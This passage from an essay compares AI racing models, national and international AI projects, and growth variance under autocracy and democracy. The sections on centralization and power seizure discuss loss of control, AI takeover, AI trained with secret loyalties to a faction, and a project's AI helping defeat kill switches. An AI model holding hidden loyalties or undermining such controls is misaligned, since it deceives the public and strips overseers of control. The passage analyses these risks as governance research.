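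In Hirshleifer's theory, one reason the risks change even without a race is that people contribute too little to a shared good when they can rely on others to provide it. This problem is worst under a best-shot rule, where one contributor is enough, and mildest under a weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for another's low contribution. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which participants contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the predicted differences.

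For AI, this suggests that companies would be tempted to leave basic safety research to each other but would have more reason to prevent their own accidents. But that second incentive weakens if their rivals are reckless. A company that eliminates its own 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe raises everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points if its rivals pose no risk, but by only 5 points if there is an even chance that one of them will cause a catastrophe anyway.

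## Models and arguments about racing, theft and seizure of power

Rivalry can increase the number of AI projects and also make each one more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of the second effect. Its model leaves out almost everything about real laboratories except the incentive to win by skimping on safety.

### The race to be first

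Each of n teams draws a capability, c, at random between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI alone determines the outcome, working with probability s and causing a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when μ is large, because most gaps between teams are then too wide to close by dropping precautions.

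Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching an equally careful rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The race settles where the gain equals the cost, because no team then wants to change its safety level:

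s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake it.

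Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might draw gives the probability of disaster. For μ = 2:

| Whose capability teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk, which is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. However, extra teams lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ (the importance of skill) at 6 and e (hostility) at 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

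Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, but their model is bound to favour a single project. A team without rivals has no reason to choose less than complete safety, and no team misjudges how safe its AI is, unlike the fallible evaluators in Sah and Stiglitz's work, so a single project carries no risk. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much danger competition adds, but not how much would remain without it. It also covers only the bad tail of outcomes, because every successful AI is worth the same to the team that builds it, so merging cannot make the best outcomes better or worse.

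People seem to copy a rival's unsafe choices. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it. They also appeared to choose it less often when their own risk was higher, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### How much slower without a race?

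*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies choosing how fast to develop AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a company that goes slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys what every company has at stake.

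Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements. Gan then asks what the same companies would do under other arrangements, including a common rule that sets every company's research pace at the level best for them jointly.

| Arrangement | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
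|---|---|---|
| Four racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires. Most of that gap comes from the prize, and the rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the danger it adds. If the scenario starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 per cent, but the prize then accounts for less of the difference.

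This effect is separate from the weakest-link effect, which Gan removes by keeping the total hazard the same for any number of companies moving at the same pace. The rise from 53 to 81 per cent therefore comes entirely from companies hurrying more. When Gan instead fixes the hazard of each company, total risk still rises with every company added, up to five.

A merged project might behave like companies under the common rule if it had one company's computers, the same goals and no foreign competitor. Aschenbrenner's project would have everyone's computers and would exist largely to beat China, so the competition would become international. The last row of the table, where the risk is 47 per cent, is probably a better guide to a project whose leaders think they can spare only a year. All of this assumes that safety research makes steady progress. If it made none, delay would only prolong the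 exposure, and in Gan's model even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

In both models, removing rivals makes development safer, and in Gan's it also makes development much slower. This is the opposite of accepting more risk to gain speed. A project could still move fast until it had a secure lead and then slow down, as Forethought hopes, but its safety would come from the slower period.

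Companies could also slow a race without merging. In Gan's model, if they all published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. If only one company adopts the coordinated pace, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls much less, to 57 per cent. The voluntary accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets up audits but does not limit speed.

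*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government help. In the pattern it studies, the firm behind always races. The leader races until its capabilities exceed what safety research can handle by a chosen margin, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. According to Gan, this pacing is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities, whereas in the older model it was dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities. The results may differ because teams in the older model choose only once, while firms that watch each other over time can respond to what they see.

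### The Manhattan Trap

A national project would end the race between American companies but not the race between countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises behind the race between countries are also reasons not to run it. The first premise is that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would give the state that built it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states know this and act rationally to survive. States would have no need to hurry if the first premise were false, and rivals would not be racing if the second were false.

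War is the earliest danger. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon be able to disable their nuclear deterrent, a limited attack on American data centres might seem less dangerous to them than waiting. Better security does not solve this, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the project's research. Without that security, though, China could steal the research and the United States would gain no lead.

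Katzke and Futerman reject three ways a race might avoid this danger. The first is that the rival does not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing. The second is that the United States conceals its progress, but the project's electricity use, buildings and supply chains would reveal it. The third is that the rival expects to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

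The next risk is loss of control. Superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew very quickly, because a gradual lead would give other states time to catch up or intervene. Methods of control are also most likely to fail during such rapid growth. A machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

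Even an obedient superintelligence would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. Katzke and Futerman write that if no institution could restrain that power, the best case might be "enlightened despotism". This is the benevolent autocrat of the growth literature, an outcome at odds with the purpose of a project meant to defend liberal democracy.

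They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can therefore expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

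The figure of one in nine depends entirely on the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example with the opposite result. A government expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If the government thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, it will build its own superintelligence.

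*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would race and when they would pause. Each state either pauses or accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe by racing. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear defeat more, both race. Between these extremes are a region where each would pause if it trusted the other and a region where the leader pauses but the laggard races. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore describes only one of the model's regions. Roussel and colleagues think that polls and expert warnings are moving governments towards the safer regions, though this depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be, which is hard to observe.

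These models offer little guidance on how a country should organize its own developers. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which lists the two-player assumption among its limitations. Three American companies racing with their government's approval might alarm China nearly as much as one national project. The trap argument concerns the very bad outcomes of any race for dominance. It also implies that the good outcomes advocates of a race expect are less likely than they think, since winning might not preserve democracy.

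### Sabotage and theft

An openly national project might still provoke rival states more than companies would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and regard it as the likely default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. These attacks might never happen, because the threat alone could persuade states to avoid provocative projects.

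Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that mutual sabotage would work like nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, and a country that launches one can be nearly certain of devastating retaliation. But AI advances in small steps, none of which is an obvious moment to attack. A country could also put its data centres underground, or rebuild them after an attack. Sabotage is dangerous for the saboteur too, since American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

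Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also note that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which is a reason not to provoke it.

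A defender of the sabotage argument, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, proposes a clearer red line: thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. The defender argues that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* similarly argues that a gap of a few months between the United States and China looks harmless today, but automated research could turn that lead into dominance. All such schemes assume that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time, a condition stated in *Refining MAIM* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence.

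Centralization would make AI development more vulnerable to physical attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security measures would concentrate the work, so one attack could do more damage. Companies with data centres scattered across the country would be harder to stop with one attack.

If the threat of sabotage worked, it would narrow the range of outcomes for as long as it lasted, since nobody would get the benefits or face the dangers of superintelligence. If it failed, the result could be war. A single national project probably makes both the threat and war more likely.

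Stealing a model's weights is a less visible way to remove a rival's lead. The same defender counts it as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current model if it wanted to. A government might centralize AI to prevent such theft, as Aschenbrenner recommends, but it is not obvious whether one large project would lose fewer secrets than several smaller ones.

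### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought research note that prompted the debate about the urn, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider racing, theft and power in turn. They find that centralization has opposing effects on most of them.

A merger would reduce domestic racing, but Hadshar and Davidson think the reduction might be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. A merger would also lose the safety benefits of competition. Rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research so as to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

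Centralizing Western AI development could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips should speed up its development and lengthen its lead, and a longer lead would let it pause with less risk of being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own companies, possibly faster than the West could. It could also blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Within the merged Western project, bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel the gain from the extra chips. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop when development became dangerous, even if its lead gave it time to do so.

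A single project would have fewer systems to secure and the government's best people to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and start before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses depend on the number of employees and buildings rather than the number of projects, and a very large project would have many of both. The government could also provide or require strong security at several separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that centralization would do more to keep models away from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

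Less racing at home makes very bad outcomes less likely. So does keeping model weights from smaller groups, especially if AI makes attack much easier than defence. A longer lead would improve the average outcome if the project used the time well, but a Chinese response could cancel the lead.

The other effects discussed here could go either way, but centralization would only concentrate power further, by an amount that depends on the project's design. This was the deciding factor for Hadshar and Davidson, whose best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad". They add that no one should be very confident that it would be good.

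Whether AI projects should merge depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and admit that they have not modelled the tradeoff. Suppose that merging cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk that someone seizes permanent power, and that the two disasters are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10 per cent, merging lowers it by only two points, so the total risk rises. If it is 50 per cent, merging lowers it by ten points, and the total risk falls. Two people who agree on these effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they start with different estimates of the takeover risk.

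They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A single project might be an unchecked monopoly close to the president, or an accountable body that lets many firms sell its models. Several companies might work under rules that prevent disasters, or under rules that waste their safety staff's time. This implies that outcomes could vary widely under either arrangement. It does not establish that they would vary more under a single project, though the unchecked monopoly has the more extreme worst case.

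### How a project could seize power

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on the project he proposes. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken that check unless they were designed to refuse such orders too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would therefore need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they doubt that a hurried, secret project would get this right.

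Hadshar and Davidson argue that having only one project would make a seizure of power more likely. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems or lose customers, so others soon have comparable systems. A monopoly can keep its best systems for itself. A small group inside it could then plan, write software and influence public opinion with tools that no court, newspaper or legislature had.

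The group might also give the AI secret loyalties, training it to serve one person or faction while it appeared to serve everyone. Government departments would then install the system themselves. Among outsiders, rival developers would be best able to detect these loyalties, and they would have a commercial motive to expose them. If there were only one project, few outsiders would have the expertise to detect them, and insiders might depend on the plotters for their jobs.

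The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be. A president's attention is limited, and a single project would get most of it. The state would depend on the project for its most important technology, and the project would depend on the state for money, land and legal protection. This mutual dependence would nearly merge two institutions that might otherwise have checked each other.

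Such a regime could last far longer than ordinary dictatorships. If AI did the policing and administration, the ruler would no longer need to keep many supporters loyal.

Even with several companies, one might automate its research, pull away from the others and end up with as much power as a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could prevent that, for instance by making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. With more companies, more executives would also be in a position to attempt a coup, though each would face others with comparable AI. The other companies may be able to stop a coup, unlike an accident that kills everyone.

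A single project could imitate some of these protections, as the pre-training scheme would, but Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than real competition. A competing company sells its products to survive, while a monopoly would sell them only because of a policy that it or the government could later reverse.

Arguments about seizure of power mainly concern the worst outcomes. But if a few people control most AI, everyone else gets worse services and less influence, which lowers the average outcome even without a coup. The best outcomes may also become less likely. Hadshar and Davidson value a future in which many groups reflect, disagree and try different ways of living, and even a competent, well-meaning monopoly might never allow it.

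### Whether governments could check each other

In a later note, Forethought comes to a different conclusion, tentatively calling an international project the most desirable feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence, ahead of an American government project and regulated private companies. Concentrated power remains one of its main reservations, but Forethought wants the project to provide the benefits of a monopoly, above all the time to pause, without letting any one country control it.

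The argument is partly statistical. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader of a coalition is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. If one democratic leader in ten had such ambitions, independently of the rest, a country acting alone would have a 10 per cent chance of being led by someone who did. The median leader of a nine-country coalition would have them only if at least five of the nine did, and the chance of that is below 0.1 per cent. Each government would also demand checks and balances for fear of what the others might do.

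The calculation makes the actual plan look safer than it is, because the United States could make most decisions alone, and those would depend on the American president's character. Involving several leaders adds protection only for major decisions, and adds less if democratic leaders tend to turn bad at the same time, as they might in a shared emergency.

An international project should be less likely than an American one to end in dictatorship, which would be an extremely bad outcome. Forethought expects it might also have a longer lead, because more countries would contribute resources. Its drawbacks mostly worsen the average outcome. A project run by nine governments would be slower than one run by a single government, and the delay could let a competitor overtake it. The weights could also be stolen from more places, because more countries would have access to them. If bureaucracy also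 made the project incompetent, the result might be the AI takeover that the monopoly was supposed to prevent.

China is the other difficulty. A United Nations project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but Forethought thinks it less feasible because it would require concessions to authoritarian states and might stall in the Security Council. The coalition would invite China to join later, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. If China declined, the race and the risk of sabotage would remain. The United States could also face threats from friendly countries. Forethought lists several pressures that might bring it into the project, including other countries threatening cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if it tried to build AGI alone.

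Hadshar and Davidson asked what would concretely stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. To address this, the later plan includes kill switches and divided encryption keys as well as votes. These might well work against a president who ordered American staff to seize the data centres. They would be less reliable if the project's AI could help defeat them, so the other governments would have to agree that it was time to act, and do so, before the AI became capable of that.

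## Growth statistics for autocracies and democracies

Countries have concentrated power to different degrees for centuries. Economists can use records of how fast many of them grew to test Sah's prediction that societies with few decision makers perform more erratically than those with many.

At first, economists mostly used growth statistics to ask whether autocracy or democracy brings faster growth on average. Weede (1996), in *Political regime type and variation in economic growth rates*, pointed out that they had found no robust difference and suggested that they might have been asking the wrong question. Democracies constrain their rulers in similar ways and so might perform similarly. Constraints on autocrats are usually weak and differ from one autocracy to another, so growth might vary more among autocracies even if the averages were equal.

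Dani Rodrik found in 2000 that growth was steadier from year to year in democracies and that long-run growth differed more among autocracies. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, quote his conclusion that authoritarian rule is "a riskier gamble" and count this "autocratic gamble" among the most firmly established facts in the field. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested Sah's prediction directly. They found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and more over time within autocracies. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies.

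Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports Almeida and Ferreira's finding that the variance of growth is 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies. The post does not specify whether this means differences between countries or swings within them. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, it would be about 2.1 times as large. In later data, the variance ratio is well below 4.5 for some periods and close to it for others.

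### Two centuries of growth

Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, combined expert ratings of political institutions with GDP estimates for 184 countries, some of which go back to 1789. A country counts as a democracy if it holds reasonably free and fair multi-party elections and scores above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Knutsen classified each country at the start of a decade, then calculated its average yearly growth in GDP per person over that decade:

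| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10th percentile | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| 5th percentile | −2.7% | −0.5% |

The last row shows that growth was below −2.7 per cent a year in one autocratic decade in twenty, a rate that shrinks an economy by about a quarter in ten years. The corresponding figure for democracies is −0.5 per cent a year, which shrinks an economy by about 5 per cent over the same period. Knutsen's examples of disaster include China during the Great Leap Forward, Zaire under Mobutu and Venezuela under Maduro.

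Autocracies have worse bad decades partly because their average growth is lower. If their growth rates had the same distribution as those of democracies, but shifted down by 1.4 points, their 5th percentile would be −1.9 per cent. The wider spread accounts for only the remaining 0.8 points of the gap, and for just 0.3 points at the 10th percentile. The spread therefore matters most for the rarest and worst results, which are also the most important ones for the tail claim about AI.

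A few extreme decades also account for much of the autocratic standard deviation. If growth in autocracies followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, one decade in twenty would have growth below −4.3 per cent. The actual cutoff for the worst twentieth is −2.7 per cent, which implies that most autocratic decades were fairly close to the average and a few were very far from it.

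The differences persist over longer periods. Between 1950 and 2000, the relatively autocratic countries ranged from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where GDP per person fell by nearly 2 per cent a year, to Taiwan, where it rose by nearly 6 per cent. Over fifty years, a 2 per cent annual decline would cut income by almost two thirds, while 6 per cent annual growth would multiply it by eighteen. The relatively democratic countries ranged from Venezuela, where GDP per person rose by about 0.5 per cent a year, to Botswana, where it rose by about 5 per cent. These ranges are a crude measure because more countries were autocratic than democratic, and a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme case. Taiwan, which became a democracy during this period, also counts as autocratic only because Knutsen averaged its democracy score over all fifty years.

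Variances are less sensitive to the size of the group. The table below adds calculations from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical GDP estimates, and from a sample of 75 countries that Easterly used:

| Growth rates compared | Variance among autocracies | Variance among democracies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knutsen's decade averages, from 1790 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Maddison decade averages, 1800–2009 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
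| Maddison decade averages, 1990–2009 | 23.1 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Easterly's country averages, 1962–1999 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

A ratio of 4.5 is therefore plausible for the late twentieth century but too high for modern history as a whole. Between 1900 and 1939, when war and the Great Depression hit several democratic economies hard, growth varied more among democracies than among autocracies.

Chance inflates the variances in the last row. Even if all autocracies had the same underlying growth rate, their 38-year averages would differ somewhat because of good and bad years. In Easterly's sample, growth within a country has a standard deviation of 5.8 points in autocracies and 2.5 in democracies. Luck alone would give the averages standard deviations of about 0.94 and 0.41 points, which are those figures divided by the square root of 38. Subtracting the squares of 0.94 and 0.41 from the variances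 in the last row leaves about 2.6 and 0.75, a ratio of 3.4. This correction assumes that each year's luck is independent of the last, but it suggests that most of the gap between the two groups is real.

Extreme values also make it harder to test whether two variances really differ. The textbook test assumes normally distributed data and often finds false differences when the data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would. A 2020 study by two of the three economists who wrote *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* therefore used robust tests. A typical robust test measures how far each country lies from the median of its own group, without squaring the distance, so that one extreme case such as Liberia cannot dominate the result. Suppose five autocracies grew by −2, 1, 2, 3 and 6 per cent and five democracies by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 per cent. Both medians are 2, but the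 average distance from the median is 2 points for the autocracies and 0.8 for the democracies. The test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large.

They found that long-run growth varies more across autocracies than across democracies, even when they excluded the richer countries. Growth prospects were especially uncertain in closed autocracies, which do not hold multi-party elections for their leaders. This would fit Sah's theory if closed autocracies have the fewest decision makers, but the two economists only conjecture that they do.

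Millemaci and colleagues confirmed the wider spread in data for 1960 to 2019. They also asked whether one kind of regime has a larger share of countries above any given growth rate, whether 0 per cent a year or 6. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and neither democracy nor autocracy has it. Someone who cared only about the chance of very fast growth could therefore reasonably choose a different regime from someone who cared only about avoiding economic collapse.

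### Swings, collapses and recoveries

A country can have one of the best decades of growth because it is recovering from one of the worst. An economy that shrinks by 5 per cent a year for ten years and then grows by 5.3 per cent a year for the next ten ends at about its original size. The economies of several former Soviet republics collapsed in the early 1990s and were among the fastest growing of the following decade. Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, had an oil boom in the 1990s and a slump after 2010. Part of the spread in ten-year growth rates therefore comes from volatility within countries, which averages out over longer periods.

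In Easterly's sample, lasting differences between countries account for only 9 per cent of the variation in yearly growth among autocracies and 13 per cent among democracies. The rest comes from good and bad years within the same country.

Knutsen measured volatility as the standard deviation of a country's yearly growth over the next ten years, and found that it was lower in democracies. This comparison could mislead if, for example, countries whose climate makes harvests unreliable also tend to be autocratic. Knutsen therefore also compared each country with itself at times when it was more and less democratic. The estimated difference between democracies and autocracies halved and was no longer statistically significant. When he replaced the yes-or-no classification with the index from 0 to 1, which also captures partial reforms, the within-country association remained significant. Other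 differences between the countries therefore probably explain some, but not all, of the apparent effect of autocracy on volatility.

Crises show a similar pattern. GDP per person fell in about a third of the years in Knutsen's data. Autocracy raised the chance of such a fall five years later by about 5 percentage points, even when he compared each country only with itself.

Few other researchers have made this stricter comparison. A search for articles published since 2000 on democracy and growth volatility that covered at least 60 countries found 14. Twelve linked autocracy to greater volatility, but only two compared countries with themselves over time. A later analysis made that comparison for 163 countries over more than two centuries and still found that democracy reduced volatility, though the effect within countries was about a third as large as the difference between countries.

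*Electing for stability* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) compares countries with one another in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, because comparing countries before and after a change of regime may miss benefits that take decades to appear. It adjusts for factors such as religion, legal tradition, climate and population density. In every decade, stable democracies had less volatile growth, by 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations of volatility across countries.

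They also tried to separate the effect of democracy from other differences between countries by using exposure to the medieval Church. The Church's marriage rules broke up large kinship groups, which may have helped representative institutions develop. If Church exposure affects today's growth swings only through democracy, comparing countries with different exposure works somewhat like an experiment. These estimates also link democracy to smaller swings in every decade, but without the high-income countries they are clearly distinguishable from zero only in the 1980s and 1990s. The assumption that exposure matters only through democracy is also debatable, since the breakup of kinship groups could have changed economies in other ways.

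Downturns can severely damage a country's long-run growth if they last long enough, though brief ones have little effect. In *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, Imam and Temple (2023) sorted five-year periods by political regime and by whether the economy was growing, stagnating or collapsing. They modelled movement between these states as a Markov chain, in which the chance of entering each state depends only on the current one. They found that growth was more likely to continue under democracy and that collapses lasted longer under autocracy, where stagnation could also turn into collapse.

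In a Markov chain, if a collapse has probability q of continuing into the next period, its expected length is 1/(1 − q) periods. To take invented numbers with five-year periods, a collapse with a 20 per cent chance of continuing lasts a little over six years on average, and one with a 60 per cent chance lasts twelve and a half. Differences in persistence could therefore turn year-to-year volatility into lasting differences between countries, even if those countries enter equally deep crises equally often.

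### Poverty, war and oil

Autocracies are more likely than democracies to be poor, at war and dependent on exports such as oil, all of which could make growth more variable under any government. A poor country can grow very fast by adopting technology that richer countries already use, or it can fail to adopt it and stagnate. Rich countries already use most of that technology, so their growth rates differ less.

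War can push a country's average growth to either extreme, depending on when it happens. In Easterly's data for 1960 to 2008, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo had civil wars late in the period and so had very poor average growth. China (counted as having a civil war during the Cultural Revolution) and Cyprus had their conflicts early and then grew quickly. Oil also has mixed effects. Oman was among the fast growers, while income per person fell in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Growth also varies more among small countries, because they have fewer industries to compensate when one does badly.

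Easterly tested ten possible causes of volatility across as many as 123 countries, and each was statistically significant on its own. A country's level of democracy accounted for 23 per cent of the differences in volatility, its commodity exports for 22 per cent and the quality of its statistics for 21 per cent. Democracy was no longer significant when Easterly included all ten, but it became significant again when he kept only civil war, population and commodity exports as alternatives. Since the poorest, most war-prone and most autocratic countries are often the same ones, this method cannot reliably separate the effects of these features. Easterly accepts that the result is not evidence against an effect of autocracy.

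Poverty probably doesn't fully explain why long-run growth varies more among autocracies, since the spread remains wider when researchers leave out richer countries. War and oil also don't seem to explain all of the volatility. In the two-century analysis, adjusting for armed conflict and income from fuel and minerals barely changed the difference between regimes, although it somewhat weakened the results on crises.

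It isn't clear that researchers should adjust for war. If a dictator starts a war that wrecks the economy, removing the effect of the war also removes part of the effect of dictatorship. Adjusting for oil dependence creates the same problem when a ruler keeps a country dependent on oil because oil revenue is easy to control. Estimates that adjust for war and oil dependence may therefore understate the effect of autocracy, though estimates that don't may overstate it.

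Stability may also require a fairly complete democracy, rather than just a few elections or a weak legislature. Easterly found that the spread of long-run growth narrows mainly among countries that score 8 or more on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. In the two-century analysis, volatility was about equally high across the lower half of the democracy index and dropped sharply only above the midpoint. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2022), in *The Political U*, studied average incomes in 162 countries and found that intermediate regimes did worse than both democracies and autocracies. They estimate that an intermediate regime lowers long-run GDP per person by about 20 per cent, mainly through political instability.

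### Figures that governments invent

Autocrats can exaggerate growth more easily than governments that face a free press and independent statisticians. Researchers estimate how much they exaggerate by comparing reported growth with satellite images of lights at night. The lights tend to brighten as an economy grows, and governments can't edit the images. If one country reports much more growth than another for the same increase in light, its figures look suspicious. By one estimate, the most authoritarian governments report 1.15 to 1.3 times their true yearly growth.

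Exaggerated growth figures make autocracies look better on average than they are, but the effect on the spread is less clear. If all autocracies multiplied their true growth by 1.3, the correct standard deviation in Knutsen's data would be about 2.5 points instead of 3.2, still above the 2.1 for democracies. But multiplying growth this way would also make recessions look worse, which no government wants. Officials have more reason to add growth in bad years than in good ones, which would hide the worst results and make autocracies look more alike than they are.

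False figures can also make an economic collapse look worse than it was. Soviet managers and officials overreported output, so part of the collapse recorded in the early 1990s may have been the loss of output that never existed. Missing data have the opposite effect, because leaving out countries that published few usable figures, such as North Korea under Kim Jong Il and Afghanistan under the Taliban, removes some of the worst results.

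Honest mistakes probably widen the spread of recorded growth rates, and statistics are least reliable in poor countries, which include most autocracies. Easterly notes that Taiwan and Bhutan, two of the great successes, and Zaire and Liberia, two of the great disasters, all had the lowest grade for data quality. He doesn't doubt that Taiwan succeeded and Liberia failed, but thinks poor data may have exaggerated both. Knutsen used GDP figures that combine several sources statistically, which reduces such errors but would not remove a falsehood that all the sources repeated.

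### Whether autocracies are faster

The greater risk in autocracies does not seem to come with higher average growth. In Knutsen's data, average growth was 1.4 percentage points lower in autocracies than in democracies. This gap probably overstates the effect of autocracy itself, because most democratic decades fall in the twentieth century, when growth was generally faster. Researchers therefore look at how growth changes when a country changes its regime.

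The best-known recent study of this kind, published in 2019, found that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. Democratization often follows a recession, after which growth would probably have recovered anyway, so the study adjusted for each country's income in the preceding years. A second method, which gave an estimate of 31 per cent, used the fact that democratization tends to spread through a region. This method assumes that a neighbour's change of regime affects a country's growth only by making that country more democratic.

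Eberhardt (2021), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, doubted that every country gains equally from democracy. He estimated a separate effect for each country that democratized, using countries that never democratized to account for worldwide trends, and found an average gain of about 10 per cent. Three other definitions of democracy gave 7, 11 and 12 per cent. He also found that leaving out between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations was enough to make the 31 per cent estimate statistically insignificant.

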